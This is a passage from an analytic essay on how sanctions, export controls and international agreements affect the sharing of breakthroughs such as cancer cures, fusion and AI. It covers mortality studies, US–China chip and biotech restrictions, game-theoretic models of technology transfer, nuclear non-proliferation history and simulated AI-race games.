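*Direct and indirect effects of economic sanctions on health*, a review of this research, reports that Iranians with multiple sclerosis paid more out of pocket for treatment under sanctions, and that more of them faced ruinous bills. The Iranian government also contributed to the country's shortages and high prices by mismanaging the foreign currency that importers needed, but banks' refusals made every import harder to arrange.

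Governments have tried to fix this by setting up approved payment channels. In January 2020, a Swiss channel backed by the US Treasury handled payment for a trial shipment of cancer and transplant drugs worth €2.3 million. A European channel, INSTEX, completed only one transaction before its owners closed it in 2023. For a new cure, a government could name a bank in advance and promise in writing not to penalise it, which would probably help patients more than another general exemption.

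### Sanctions and mortality

Sanctions can also damage health by making a country poorer, even when they don't block medicine. Rodríguez, Rendón and Weisbrot (2025), in *Effects of international sanctions on age-specific mortality*, estimated that sanctions imposed by individual governments or blocs, without the United Nations, were associated with 564,258 deaths a year (95% confidence interval about 368,000 to 761,000), similar to the toll from armed conflict.

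The researchers compared death rates in 152 countries over about fifty years from 1971. Governments often impose sanctions on countries where war or repression is already killing people, so a simple comparison of sanctioned and unsanctioned countries would mislead. The researchers therefore gave more weight to unsanctioned countries that resembled the sanctioned ones, and checked whether deaths had started rising before the sanctions began. They also used instrumental variables, which are factors that make sanctions more likely but should affect deaths only through the sanctions.

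Death rates rose by about 9% among children under five and by 2% among people aged 60 to 80. Where 50 of every 1,000 children would otherwise die before age five, a 9% rise means four or five more deaths. CEPR's *Sanctions Are as Deadly as Armed Conflicts* suggests that US sanctions may be the deadliest because they often target a country's whole economy.

The confidence interval does not capture all of the estimate's uncertainty. Statistical adjustment cannot fully separate the effects of sanctions from those of the crisis that provoked them, and many sanctioned countries keep poor records of deaths. The researchers' institute, CEPR, has long criticised US sanctions, so replication by others would be valuable. A published reply, *Beyond national resilience* (Sajadi, Moradi-Lakeh and colleagues, 2025), accepts the evidence as "compelling" and argues about who should be liable for the harm.

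Other studies disagree about which sanctions do the most damage. Rodríguez and colleagues found no clear effect of UN sanctions, but research cited in *Direct and indirect effects of economic sanctions on health* found that they shortened life expectancy by 1.2 to 1.4 years. Both results come from comparisons between countries, so the method seems to matter a lot.

Studies within one country can show cause and effect more clearly. *The impact of economic sanctions on health and health systems*, a systematic review, describes how Parker and colleagues studied US measures against minerals from militia-controlled mines in the Democratic Republic of Congo. They compared infant deaths before and after the measures, in affected and unaffected areas, and at different distances from mines. More infants died where the measures affected mining, probably because their families lost income.

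The review also lists research that found higher child mortality in Iraq under the sanctions of the 1990s. But Tim Dyson and Valeria Cetorelli argued in 2017 that Iraq's government had manipulated an influential survey that appeared to show child deaths doubling, and later surveys did not find such a rise.

Broad economic sanctions probably kill many people, though the number could be well above or below 564,000. That figure is a poor guide to the effect of withholding one cure, because it includes deaths from poverty, bad water and collapsing health services. The harm from withholding a cure would depend mainly on how many people in the country had the disease and could otherwise have got treatment.

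### Cuba's lung cancer vaccine

Sanctions can also keep a medicine out of the country that imposes them. Cuba's Center of Molecular Immunology developed CIMAvax, a vaccine for people who already have lung cancer. It trains the immune system to attack a growth signal called EGF that many lung tumours depend on. Because of US sanctions, researchers at Roswell Park, a cancer centre in Buffalo, New York, could not simply order some and test it.

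Roswell Park's researchers needed a Treasury licence before they could begin laboratory research on a Cuban-made therapy, one of them told Healio (2017). They received it in 2014 and then asked the FDA for permission to run a trial, a step the researcher described as straightforward. In October 2016, Roswell Park announced that it was the first American centre with FDA authorisation to sponsor a trial of a Cuban-made therapy. *Short-Term Goals and Long-Term Implications* (Piljac Žegarac, 2017) reports that the Obama administration let Cuban medicines into the United States that same month, for the first time in more than 50 years. US researchers also no longer needed a licence to work with Cuban partners, according to Vice News' *Cuba's renewed relationship with the U.S. could revolutionize cancer treatments*.

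The delay probably did American patients little harm, because CIMAvax is not a cure. Pharmafile's *FDA approves clinical trial of Cuban lung cancer vaccine* (2016) reports median survival in an earlier trial of 12.4 months with the vaccine and 9.4 months without it. Those figures leave out vaccinated patients who received fewer than four doses, some of whom may have been too ill to continue. Across the wider group of patients, the medians were 10.8 and 8.9 months, and the difference was not statistically significant.

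Roswell Park also got a licence to set up a joint company with the Cuban centre in a special economic zone at Mariel. By the time the company launched in 2018, the Trump administration had put the zone on a list of places off limits to American businesses. John Kavulich, who heads a US–Cuba trade council, told the Miami Herald that officials would probably have refused the licence if Roswell Park had applied then. American access to a Cuban cure could depend on who is president when the application is made, although any president would face far more pressure to approve a licence for a drug that cured lung cancer.

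### Chinese cancer drugs in the United States

The United States relies much more on China than on Cuba for new cancer drugs. American companies often pay a Chinese developer for the right to test and sell its drug outside China. In 2022, for example, the US company Summit agreed to pay China's Akeso $500 million upfront for rights to ivonescimab, a lung cancer antibody. In a later trial in China, patients on ivonescimab went a median of 11.1 months before their cancer got worse or they died, compared with 5.8 months for patients on Merck's bestselling drug Keytruda.

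Pharmaceutical Executive's *What Steps US Regulators Are Taking to Promote Domestic Investment* (2026) reports that Chinese companies announced $43 billion in licensing deals in the first five months of 2026. The amount paid may be much lower, since such totals usually include payments that depend on a drug's success.

On October 22, 2026, the Treasury proposed restricting some of these deals under a 2025 law on US investment in rival countries. Owens and Bettelheim (2026) report in *New scrutiny for China biotech deals* that the proposal covers ordinary pills, vaccines, antibodies, and cell and gene therapies. It could stop Americans from buying shares in Chinese biotech companies, making certain loans to them or forming joint ventures with them. The stated worries include biological weapons and US dependence on Chinese supplies. The Treasury also admits that restrictions could create "significant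 public health risks".

The proposal does not list licensing, so a US company could probably still buy the rights to a Chinese cure, but many licensing deals also include shares. AsiaOne's *Proposed US curbs force rethink of China biotech deals* (2026) cites an analysis of 56 large deals since January 2025 that found at least nine used structures the government might scrutinise. The rule is due to be final by March 2027, and the uncertainty has already stalled some deals. One investment bank said a company paused talks over a gene therapy for kidney disease because of China's proposed export controls, though the talks later resumed.

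A Senate bill introduced in August would extend the investment law to drug licences (Bergeson and Hutton, 2026). This would give officials a say over an American company's deal to license a Chinese cancer drug, even if the company bought no shares in the developer.

Drug regulators can also keep out a foreign medicine for reasons unrelated to national security. In 2022, the FDA refused to approve sintilimab, a Chinese lung cancer drug that Eli Lilly had planned to sell at a discount of about 40%. The main trial had taken place only in China, and the FDA wanted evidence from patients more like those in the United States. A Chinese company with a cure could avoid that problem by including American patients in its trials from the start, though that is harder without American partners.

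So far, US officials have mostly tried to stop American money from building up China's drug industry, while still letting American patients get Chinese drugs. They would find it very hard to defend banning a rival's proven cancer cure. A more likely but less visible harm is that a promising drug might never reach large trials because its developer could not raise the money. European companies could fund the developer instead, and a lawyer quoted by AsiaOne expects the proposed US rules to help them do so.

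### What chip controls have done to China

AI chips offer better evidence of what happens when a leading country withholds a technology for years. The United States has restricted sales of the most advanced chips to China since October 2022. It later allowed Nvidia, the leading designer, to sell China an older model, the H200. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) reports that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from that generation to China in the third quarter but is no longer shipping them.

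Chinese companies could also rent chips in other countries. A US rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 aims to stop this, which BIS (2026) describes as a way around the existing controls. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence if they know a data centre will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. The limit is equivalent to roughly 760 H200 chips and applies to companies looking for cancer drugs as well as those building weapons.

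The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, with an exception for many US-owned buyers. A researcher in Brazil could therefore wait longer for chips because of a dispute between the United States and China. The Straits Times' *US to curb China’s access to AI chips as Trump heads to Asia* (2026) says the rule followed reports that Commerce officials had ignored smuggling.

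There is good evidence that the controls slow Chinese AI companies. Tencent said in November that its next model would be late, and Alibaba expects slower growth in cloud computing until 2028. An analyst quoted in EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (2026) blames the shortage of chips. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a technology newsletter, estimates that the US lead has grown to about nine months, up from three to six.

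Opponents reply that the controls also give Chinese companies a protected home market. Nvidia's chief executive at the time, Jensen Huang, said the company had about 95% of China's market before the controls. *Nvidia loses its AI chip edge in China* (2026) cites estimates by the research firm Bernstein that Nvidia's share fell to about 40% in 2025 and would be around 8% in 2026, while Huawei's would reach about 50%. *US export controls actually helped China iron out tech supply chain 'chokepoints'* (Hale, 2026) describes a report that supports the opponents' view.

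Market share is weak evidence here, because Nvidia would lose sales under a ban even if Huawei's chips never improved. China was also subsidising its chip industry long before 2022. But the controls gave Chinese companies a much stronger reason to buy local chips, and the AI developer DeepSeek has adapted its latest model to run on Huawei's.

Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) estimates the possible effects of the two policies. The table shows the computing power installed in the United States in 2030 as a multiple of what Chinese companies could use.

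| US policy | China struggles to expand chip production | China expands it successfully |
|---|---|---|
| Looser controls, with access through US cloud companies | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict, well-enforced controls | 17 times | 5 times |

If opponents are right that strict controls would turn a struggling Chinese chip industry into a successful one, the US lead in 2030 would be fivefold under either policy. The lead in 2027 would still be larger under the strict policy, at twelvefold rather than sevenfold. On these estimates, controls give the United States several years of advantage, but their longer-term value depends on how much they speed up Chinese production.

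Chips are also unusually easy to withhold. The most advanced ones require machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes and that China cannot buy. A cancer pill doesn't depend on a single supplier in this way, since a rival's chemists could copy it from the published patent. Fusion is in between, because a rival could read the physics papers but might need years to make reliable magnets. An export ban would delay a rival's fusion programme much longer than its supply of a simple pill.

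### Limiting who can use the strongest AI

A country can also affect who makes the next breakthrough by limiting access to the AI that might find it. In January 2025, the Biden administration issued a rule that would have required licences to export the weights of some advanced AI models. The Trump administration never enforced it, and the November 2026 rule removed that control. AI companies therefore make many of these decisions themselves, as they did when they withheld the weaknesses they found in cryptography.

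In April 2026, Anthropic gave its Claude Mythos Preview model only to selected organisations because it was so good at hacking. In November, the company released two versions of one underlying model, as described in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. Anyone in a supported country can use Fable, which has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. Biomedical organisations can apply for access to Mythos. If a researcher wanted to engineer a virus to attack tumours, Fable might refuse some questions that a colleague could ask Mythos.

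These safeguards have a good purpose, since similar knowledge could help someone make a dangerous virus. Their effect on poorer countries will depend on how Anthropic judges applications. If the company requires strong security, as OpenAI does for its life sciences model GPT-Rosalind, it could still let researchers at small universities work through an approved hospital or laboratory elsewhere.

Access to AI models can depend on nationality as well as security. Since September 2025, Anthropic has barred majority Chinese-owned companies from using its models, even if they operate outside China. Parekh reports that US companies are also trying to stop Chinese developers from training their own models on the answers of American ones.

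If such restrictions leave Chinese laboratories nine months behind, patients may hardly notice, because trials of a cancer drug take many years. But patents generally go to the first inventor to file, so a nine-month lead could determine which country's company holds the patent on a cure for the next twenty years.

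## How sharing or withholding changes rivalry between states

A government that withholds a breakthrough from a rival hopes to keep the rival weaker. Sharing makes the rival richer, so it can buy more from the sharer and has more to lose from a war, but it can also afford more weapons. Researchers have built formal models to work out which effect is larger. They call the country ahead the leader and the country behind the laggard.

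### Weapons and consumer goods

*Geopolitical Frictions and Technology Transfers* (Camacho, Garfinkel and colleagues, 2025) models two countries that divide their resources between weapons and consumer goods. The country with better technology first decides whether to offer it to the other, which then decides whether to accept. Both then choose how many weapons to make. The technology is dual-use in the broad sense that it makes the receiving country better at producing both weapons and consumer goods.

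With probability σ there is peace, and each country consumes the goods it made. Otherwise there is a conflict. All the goods go into one pool, and each country's share of the pool equals its share of the weapons. If the leader makes X₁ goods and G₁ weapons, and the laggard makes X₂ and G₂, the leader can expect to consume:

U₁ = σX₁ + (1 − σ) × G₁/(G₁ + G₂) × (X₁ + X₂)

A conflict in this model can be a war or a negotiation in which the better-armed side gets better terms.

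In the table, the chance of peace is 20% and the leader has 100 units of resources. Each country makes the number of weapons that is best for it, given what the other makes.

| Laggard's resources | Leader's weapons | Laggard's weapons | Leader's payoff | Laggard's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15 | 5 | 68 | 16 |
| 10 | 20 | 10 | 59 | 22 |
| 25 | 25 | 25 | 45 | 30 |
| 50 | 30 | 30 | 50 | 40 |
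| 100 | 40 | 40 | 60 | 60 |

A laggard with 5 units makes only weapons, because it can take far more than it could produce. If new technology raises it to 25, it still makes only weapons, but five times as many. The leader then has to arm more heavily and still gets a smaller share of the pool, so its payoff falls from 68 to 45. Above 25, the laggard also makes goods, which add to the pool, and the leader's payoff rises to 60 when the two countries are equal.

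The leader therefore loses from a modest transfer to a distant rival but gains from one that brings a closer rival near parity. Even raising the laggard from 5 to 100 would leave the leader worse off, with 60 instead of 68. Full parity benefits the leader only if the laggard starts above about 9. Camacho and colleagues describe countries too far behind for the leader to want to help as being in a "low-technology trap".

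The trap is wider when the laggard is less able to absorb the technology. If the laggard could reach only half the leader's productivity, the leader would get 50 after a transfer, so it would refuse to help any country that started below about 18. If the laggard could reach only a quarter, the leader would never share.

The trap narrows as peace becomes more likely. With a 60% chance of peace, the leader would get 78 with the laggard at 5 and 80 at parity, so it would share. If peace were certain, neither country would arm and the leader would have no reason to refuse to share. In the model, the United States therefore has almost no reason to keep a fusion design from Kenya, because conflict between them is very unlikely. The poor countries at risk of the trap are those on bad terms with the leader, such as Iran or North Korea.

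The model fits US policy towards China poorly. China's economy is nearly two-thirds the size of America's at market exchange rates, which would put it at about 65 in the example. The leader gains from sharing at that level, yet the United States restricts China's access to advanced chips. This may be because US officials see those chips as largely military. In the model, an improvement that helps the laggard only with weapons always hurts the leader. Camacho and colleagues also find that the leader can lose from any transfer, however close the rival is, if extra resources add less and less to the output of consumer goods.

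The leader's gain near parity is also odd because it comes from the chance to seize some of the laggard's extra goods. In practice, countries are more likely to benefit from a rival's growth through trade, which the main model leaves out. Preliminary results in a September 2025 version of Camacho and colleagues' paper suggest that large gains from trade can make a transfer more attractive to both countries.

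### Whether a cure or fusion would help a rival to arm

The result changes if the technology improves only the production of consumer goods. The leader is then always willing to share it, according to Camacho and colleagues, but the laggard might refuse.

Suppose both countries could make 100 weapons if they made nothing else, but the laggard is only 5% as productive as the leader at making goods. The laggard gives up little by arming, so it makes only weapons. If a technology transfer raised its civilian productivity to 25% of the leader's, it would move about a third of its resources into goods, and the leader would respond by making slightly more weapons. If the chance of peace stayed at 20%, the leader's payoff would rise from 27 to 33, while the laggard's would slip from 46 to 45. The laggard would have more goods but would lose more of them in a conflict.

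No government is likely to refuse a cancer cure for this reason. The main benefit of a cure is longer life, which a rival can't seize after a war.

A cure also has some military value. Camacho and colleagues list healthcare among the things that raise a country's productivity in both weapons and goods, since healthy people can work in arms factories as well as bakeries. For cancer, this effect is probably small. The median American patient is diagnosed in their late sixties, so many of the people a cure saved would already have retired.

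Cheap power would help arms factories too. Americans spend less than 2% of national income on electricity, so halving its price would raise the country's output by roughly 1% at first. In the original example, where the technology helps with weapons and goods alike, a 1% gain for a laggard at 5 would leave the leader about 0.1 units worse off, while the same percentage gain for a laggard at 65 would leave the leader about 0.1 units better off. Effects this small give a leader little reason to withhold a cure or cheap electricity from a rival.

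Fusion could matter more to rivalry between states if a rival used the power to run AI data centres, since AI has many military uses. Tritium is the hardest part of the technology for the leading country to share with a rival because it is used in nuclear weapons, but governments already control it separately from reactors.

Cold War history broadly supports the distinction between civilian and dual-use technology. In the late 1950s, the American virologist Albert Sabin gave Soviet scientists the weakened virus strains for his oral polio vaccine. They vaccinated more than ten million people in 1959, and the United States benefited from sharing with its main rival because the results helped persuade US regulators to approve the vaccine. But in the late 1940s, the United States had withheld equipment for penicillin factories in Eastern Europe, partly because officials feared that it could also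 be used to make biological weapons. They were less concerned about the finished medicine than about the means of making it, and today's export controls on fermenters reflect the same priority.

### Evidence from patents

Camacho and colleagues tested their model on the patents that inventors from one country obtained in another between 1995 and 2018. They used these patents to measure technology transfer and treated sanctions as a sign of conflict. They classed countries in the top half of the world's patent rankings as leaders and the rest as laggards.

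Sanctions on their own had no clear effect. When there were sanctions between a leader and a laggard, though, doubling the gap in patents was associated with about 6% fewer patents from the leader to the laggard. Doubling the laggard's own patents, a proxy for its absorptive capacity, was associated with about 17% more. Both results match the model's predictions. The analysis controlled for anything that made a country more attractive to all foreign inventors in a given year, such as faster growth. In a comparison of only the top and bottom quarters of countries, the result for absorptive capacity was no longer statistically significant.

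The bigger problem is that a foreign patent is a weak sign of technology transfer. A company that patents a drug in Russia gains the right to stop Russians from copying it, and Russian chemists could already read the company's American patent. Companies also decide where to file, whereas the model is about governments. The test doesn't separate civilian from dual-use technology either, so it cannot show whether leaders treat cures differently. Finally, the test uses patents to measure transfers, the gap and absorptive capacity, and this overlap alone could produce part of the pattern.

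Companies have their own reasons to avoid licensing technology to countries on bad terms with their government. Lam and Santacreu, in *Technology, Geopolitics, and Trade*, find that flows of technology between countries are far more sensitive to political distance than trade in goods, especially where protection for intellectual property is weak. The effect has grown since 2017. In their model, companies charge higher royalties to cover some of the risk that a foreign licensee will break the contract, but they also license less. Even without government intervention, the owner of a cure might hesitate to license it to a manufacturer in a rival country whose courts might not enforce the agreement.

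Rivalry also affects who works together. *Geopolitical Fragmentation and the Geography of 5G Innovation* (2026) finds that a typical increase (one standard deviation) in a measure of political fragmentation made collaboration between American and Chinese inventors working on 5G mobile networks about a quarter less likely. Mobile networks have obvious security uses, so the effect on cancer research may be smaller.

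### Trading discoveries for restraint

In the model of weapons and goods, the leader can only share or refuse, but a real leader could also ask for something in return. Eoghan Stafford and Robert Trager study a pact in which the leader shares some of its discoveries and the laggard agrees not to pursue one dangerous kind of technology. The Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, has published a summary of their work. *The IAEA Solution* is named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries with civilian nuclear technology and checks that they are not building weapons.

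No world government can enforce such a pact, so each side has to find it worth keeping. The leader can't simply pay the laggard to stay out of the race, because the leader keeps doing research while the laggard stands still. Suppose that after five years the laggard would be too far behind to catch up. The leader would then have no reason to go on paying. The laggard would expect this, so it would rejoin the race in year four, while it still had a chance. Knowing that, the leader wouldn't pay in year four either. The same reasoning applies to year three and then to year two, so the two sides never make a deal. A single large payment doesn't solve the problem, because the laggard could take the money and race anyway.

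Sharing discoveries can keep the gap between a leading state and a laggard from growing. Both sides have a reason to keep to such a pact, because the laggard can go back to racing if the leader stops sharing, and the leader can stop sharing if it catches the laggard racing. According to the summary, these pacts can work even when neither side can monitor the other perfectly.

When the rewards for winning are high, a pact is possible only if the gap between the two countries is neither too small nor too large. As a simplified example, suppose winning the race is worth 100, and the laggard must give up 5 to compete and would win with probability p. Under a pact, the laggard would gain discoveries worth 20, and the leader would lose 10 in sales or advantage.

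If p is the laggard's chance of winning, the laggard can expect 100p − 5 from racing, so it accepts the pact only if p is 25% or less. The leader can expect to lose 100p if the laggard races, so it offers the pact only if p is at least 10%. A laggard with a 40% chance would rather race than accept the pact. One with an 8% chance would also race, because the leader would rather take that small risk than offer to share.

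Lower stakes would not necessarily make the leader more willing to share. If winning were worth only 20, the leader would share only with a laggard that had at least an even chance of winning.

A cancer cure would fit this kind of pact badly. Sharing works in the model because the knowledge keeps the laggard close enough to resume the race. A cure would do nothing to keep a country close in a race to build, say, autonomous weapons, so giving it away would be much like paying money. The leader also could not take back a simple pill's formula if the laggard cheated, and cutting off supplies of a more complicated treatment would mean letting patients die. Fusion know-how might work better, particularly if the dangerous technology were nuclear.

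A technology's strategic usefulness also has opposite effects on sharing in the two models. In the model of weapons and goods, the leader may refuse to share a technology because it has military uses. In Stafford and Trager's model, the shared knowledge has to be useful in the race, because otherwise the leader could safely break its promise later.

Sharing that helps a laggard catch up could also lead it to use a risky technology sooner. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a related model, examines when states use new technologies before learning how to make them safe. In the model, a laggard that is fairly weak, or on only moderately hostile terms with the leader, starts using a risky technology only after catching up.

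### The nuclear bargain

Nuclear technology is the best historical test of these ideas, because the same science produces electricity and bombs. *International Control of Powerful Technology* reviews attempts between 1944 and 1951 to prevent a nuclear arms race while sharing the benefits of atomic energy. Under the best-known proposal, the US Baruch Plan of 1946, an international authority would have controlled all dangerous nuclear work, and the United States would have given up its bombs once the controls were in place. The Soviet Union rejected the plan and tested its own bomb three years later, so the US lead may have been too small for a deal.

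In his Atoms for Peace speech in December 1953, President Dwight Eisenhower proposed sharing civilian nuclear technology through a new international agency, which became the International Atomic Energy Agency in 1957. The United States then provided research reactors or training to dozens of countries, including Iran, Israel and Pakistan. American officials hoped to win friends before the Soviet Union did, and the Soviets soon offered reactors of their own.

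Some of this help went towards weapons. Canada gave India a research reactor in the 1950s, and the United States supplied heavy water to run it. India promised to use the reactor only for peaceful purposes, then used plutonium from it in its first nuclear test in 1974, which it called a "peaceful nuclear explosion".

#### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 turned nuclear sharing into a formal bargain. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and agreed to IAEA inspections. In return, the treaty gave them the right to take part in "the fullest possible exchange" of peaceful nuclear technology. The five countries that had already tested weapons could keep them for the time being but promised to negotiate towards disarmament.

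The United States and the Soviet Union mainly wanted to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Countries without these weapons objected to a treaty that favoured the countries that had them, and pressed for civilian nuclear technology in return. Several of them, such as West Germany, Italy and Sweden, had enough industry to build a bomb within years. This fits Stafford and Trager's model, in which the leader makes concessions only to laggards that could plausibly compete.

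In 1963, President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Only nine have them today. Almost every country belongs to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later.

It is unclear how much of this success came from sharing technology. West Germany and Japan had American protection, which reduced their need for a bomb, and Moscow kept tight control over its allies in Eastern Europe. Dane Swango argued in 2014 that the United States did not see civilian help as its side of a bargain when it negotiated the treaty. Suppliers have also helped countries outside the treaty. In 2008, the United States agreed to civilian nuclear trade with India, which had tested weapons again by then.

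Technology promised under a treaty can take decades to arrive. Egypt ratified the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1981, partly in the hope of buying nuclear power plants, but work on its first power reactor, at El Dabaa, began only in 2022. The treaty commits members to exchange nuclear technology but sets no quantity, price or deadline.

#### Whether civilian help spread weapons

Matthew Fuhrmann, an American political scientist, argued in 2009 that peaceful nuclear help had made nuclear weapons more likely to spread. He collected more than 2,000 civilian nuclear agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. Countries that received this help were more likely to start a weapons programme and to succeed in building a bomb, especially if they faced military threats. He also found that joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty made a country less likely to start a programme.

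Fuhrmann's figures could partly reflect what governments wanted before they got help, because a government that already wants a bomb has an extra reason to ask for a civilian reactor. Christoph Bluth stressed these motives in a published 2010 exchange with Fuhrmann. Matthew Kroenig, another critic, argued that the type of help matters more. His research linked weapons to help with the most sensitive steps, such as enriching uranium and extracting plutonium, but not to civilian help in general.

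Nicholas Miller found in 2017 that countries with nuclear power programmes had not been significantly more likely to get nuclear weapons. He argued that a power programme gives a country more technical ability, but also makes secret weapons work easier to detect and sanctions more costly. A country that depends on foreign fuel for its electricity risks losing that fuel if the supplier finds a hidden bomb programme.

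These findings conflict less than the dispute suggests, because civilian help makes a bomb easier to build, while inspections and the threat of losing supplies make a government less likely to try. In its early years, Atoms for Peace provided civilian help with little inspection and little threat of cutting off supplies. Withholding the most sensitive equipment also seems to matter, so a supplier can share a lot while keeping that equipment back.

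Countries could export fusion plants on condition that inspectors could account for the tritium and check that nobody was using the neutrons to make bomb material. A cancer pill would need no such conditions. Some equipment for producing antibodies might, but it would be harder to inspect, because a fermenter could make medicine one month and grow a dangerous germ the next without leaving a stockpile that inspectors could count, as they can with plutonium.

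### Competition for poorer countries

A poorer country may benefit from a rivalry between great powers if it is not part of that rivalry. Minnich (2025), in *Trump, U.S.-China competition, and the future of technology transfer*, compares great powers to companies in a market with few sellers. A company with no competitors can refuse to share its technology and still make sales. Minnich's example is ASML, the only maker of the most advanced chip-making machines. ASML relies heavily on sales to China but has not handed over meaningful technology, even when that would have been legal. Once there is a second seller, the buyer can ask each for a better offer.

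The Cold War provides some evidence for this. In 1956, the United States and Britain withdrew an offer to help pay for Egypt's Aswan High Dam, and the Soviet Union financed it instead. The dam later supplied a large share of Egypt's electricity. The United States supported licensing American technology to companies in allied countries such as Japan.

The largest Cold War transfer went to China. Minnich reports that between 1953 and 1960 the Soviet Union set up more than 200 industrial projects there, sent as many as 10,000 experts and educated more than 50,000 Chinese engineers. Chinese steelmakers and other heavy industries benefited for decades, but the Soviet Union did not gain a lasting ally. It withdrew its experts in 1960, China tested a nuclear bomb in 1964, and troops from the two countries fought on their border in 1969. Models that treat the chance of peace as fixed leave out the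 risk that a friend who receives technology will become a better-armed rival a few years later.

Withholding can also change the chance of peace. In July 1941, the United States froze Japan's assets, which in effect cut off most of its oil. American officials wanted to restrain Japan's expansion in Asia, but the shortage pushed Japanese leaders towards seizing oil fields in South-East Asia, and they attacked Pearl Harbor that December. In the 60% example, the leader would get 78 by withholding from a laggard at 5. If the refusal lowered the chance of peace to 20%, the leader would get only 68. Few countries would go to war over a cancer drug, but a country that relied on foreign-owned fusion plants might react strongly to a threat to shut them down.

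China and the United States are now competing in a similar way. Minnich points to Gulf governments that have used the competition to seek battery technology and AI data centres. Chinese companies' planned investment in factories for batteries, solar panels and other clean technology has also risen sharply, mostly outside North America, Europe and north-east Asia. This is only suggestive evidence for the argument, because the trade war with the United States has also pushed Chinese companies to build factories abroad, and local engineers do not necessarily learn much from a factory.

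A country's bargaining power also depends on what the great powers want from it. Saudi Arabia has oil, money and a strategic location. Malawi has much less to offer, so a US-Chinese contest over fusion might bring it little. Goodwill may be enough reason to share a medicine, however, because a donor can win favourable headlines in a small country for a few million dollars.

#### If the United States and China made a deal

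Minnich also considers a "grand bargain" in which the United States and China agree to reduce their rivalry. Each would then have less reason to offer other countries technology in return for political support, and poorer countries could lose out. He thinks such a deal is possible, given President Trump's interest in one, but that it would be difficult to reach and even more difficult to maintain.

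The history of smallpox suggests that cooperation between rivals can also help poorer countries. In 1958 the Soviet Union proposed eradicating the disease worldwide, and it donated more than a billion doses of vaccine. The United States later provided money and experts, including the American doctor who led the campaign at WHO. Smallpox had killed hundreds of millions of people in the twentieth century before WHO declared it eradicated in 1980. Both superpowers benefited too, because they could stop vaccinating their own people. They would not benefit in the same way from curing cancer in poor countries, since cancer does not spread across borders. A US-Chinese deal could therefore help or hurt poorer countries, depending on whether it included them.

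Competition between companies could matter as much as competition between governments. Minnich (2026) argues in *Divide and Conquer* that companies in a weak position have the strongest reasons to trade technology for access to new markets, particularly when an industry has many companies of unequal size. If AI helped three companies find similar cancer drugs, the one with the smallest sales might offer Brazil a factory and training in exchange for access to its market, whereas a company with the only cure would not need to. A fusion company that had fallen behind its competitors might make a similar offer.

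### Agreements in simulated AI races

No countries have yet made a pact that trades AI discoveries for restraint, so some researchers use role-playing games to explore how one might work. In Intelligence Rising, teams play the US and Chinese governments and large technology companies competing to build extremely powerful AI. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws lessons from 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024.

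Teams often left negotiations until late in the game, when one side was close to winning, and usually failed to find terms that satisfied both governments. When teams did reach a hasty agreement, someone often broke it, and cyberattacks or military action followed in the closing minutes. Deception was common too. In one example, a team playing Microsoft signs a treaty not to advance AI until safety research is complete, then secretly keeps advancing it.

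The games ended best when teams recognised the danger early, spent years of game time building trust, and agreed on strict checks. The people who ran the games also came to think that an agreement had to assure both democratic and non-democratic governments that they would keep their independence. A country that fears for its survival may not settle for a share of the benefits, however generous. In that case, offers of cures or cheap energy would work better alongside security promises than in place of them. American protection, for example, helped keep West Germany and Japan from building nuclear weapons.

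The games are weak evidence of what governments would do. The same three people helped design the games, ran them and wrote up the lessons. They also decided on the spot whether many of the players' actions succeeded, so their expectations could have shaped the outcomes. They filled in the standard record for only 17 of the 43 games. Most games included people who worked in AI or were training to, and the five conference games took place at events for effective altruists, many of whom already worried about AI risks. Players who broke a treaty also risked much less than real leaders, who could lose an election or a war.

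The game's format may partly explain the late betrayals. A pact like Stafford and Trager's holds because each side would lose future benefits by cheating. Players who know that a game will end in ten minutes have almost no future benefits to lose. Real governments do not usually know when a rivalry will end, which makes cooperation easier. But if leaders believed that the first country to build a very powerful AI would win for good, they might also see little to lose by cheating in the final months of the race. A pact would have the best chance if leaders agreed to it well before then.

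## Promises to share made before the breakthrough

Teams in the simulated AI races often failed to agree because they waited until one side was close to winning. A cure or a working reactor raises the same problem. Before anyone knows who will succeed, each competitor gives up little by promising to share, and the promise protects it if someone else gets there first. Afterwards, the winner bears the full loss from sharing and gets nothing in return.

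Suppose ten companies each have a 10% chance of finding a cure that will make $50 billion in profit, and each considers promising a tenth of that profit to patients in poorer countries. Before anyone finds the cure, the promise costs each company $500 million on average. If they wait until one of them has found it, the same promise costs that company $5 billion and the other nine nothing.

A promise between countries can also work as insurance. Suppose two countries each have wealth of 20, and one of them, with equal odds, will make a breakthrough worth 100. Without an agreement, one ends up with 120 and the other with 20. If they agree that the winner will give the loser 30, they end up with 90 and 50. Each country's expected wealth is 70 either way, but extra wealth usually does more good in a poorer country. If a country's welfare rises with the square root of its wealth, the agreement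 raises each country's expected welfare from 7.7 to 8.3.

A country that expects to win has less use for insurance. In this example, it would refuse the agreement if it put its chance of winning above about 64%. A country with no chance of winning would accept, but it has nothing to offer the others. The United States and China might therefore promise to share with each other as insurance, but this gives neither of them a reason to include Malawi. Malawi would have to rely on a moral claim or find something else to trade.

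Once the result is known, the winner is richer if it keeps the 30 it promised. It will pay only if breaking the promise would cost it more than that, for example because a court would order it to pay or because someone else holds a deposit. A generous promise also weakens the incentive to do the research. In the example, it cuts the gap between winning and losing from 100 to 40.

### The moral case for sharing

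Gabriel and Kasirzadeh argue that everyone is entitled to benefit materially from any technology that could transform many parts of life for the better. Gabriel works at Google DeepMind, so his employer could owe a great deal under this principle. He and Kasirzadeh rely on five arguments together, because each one has gaps.

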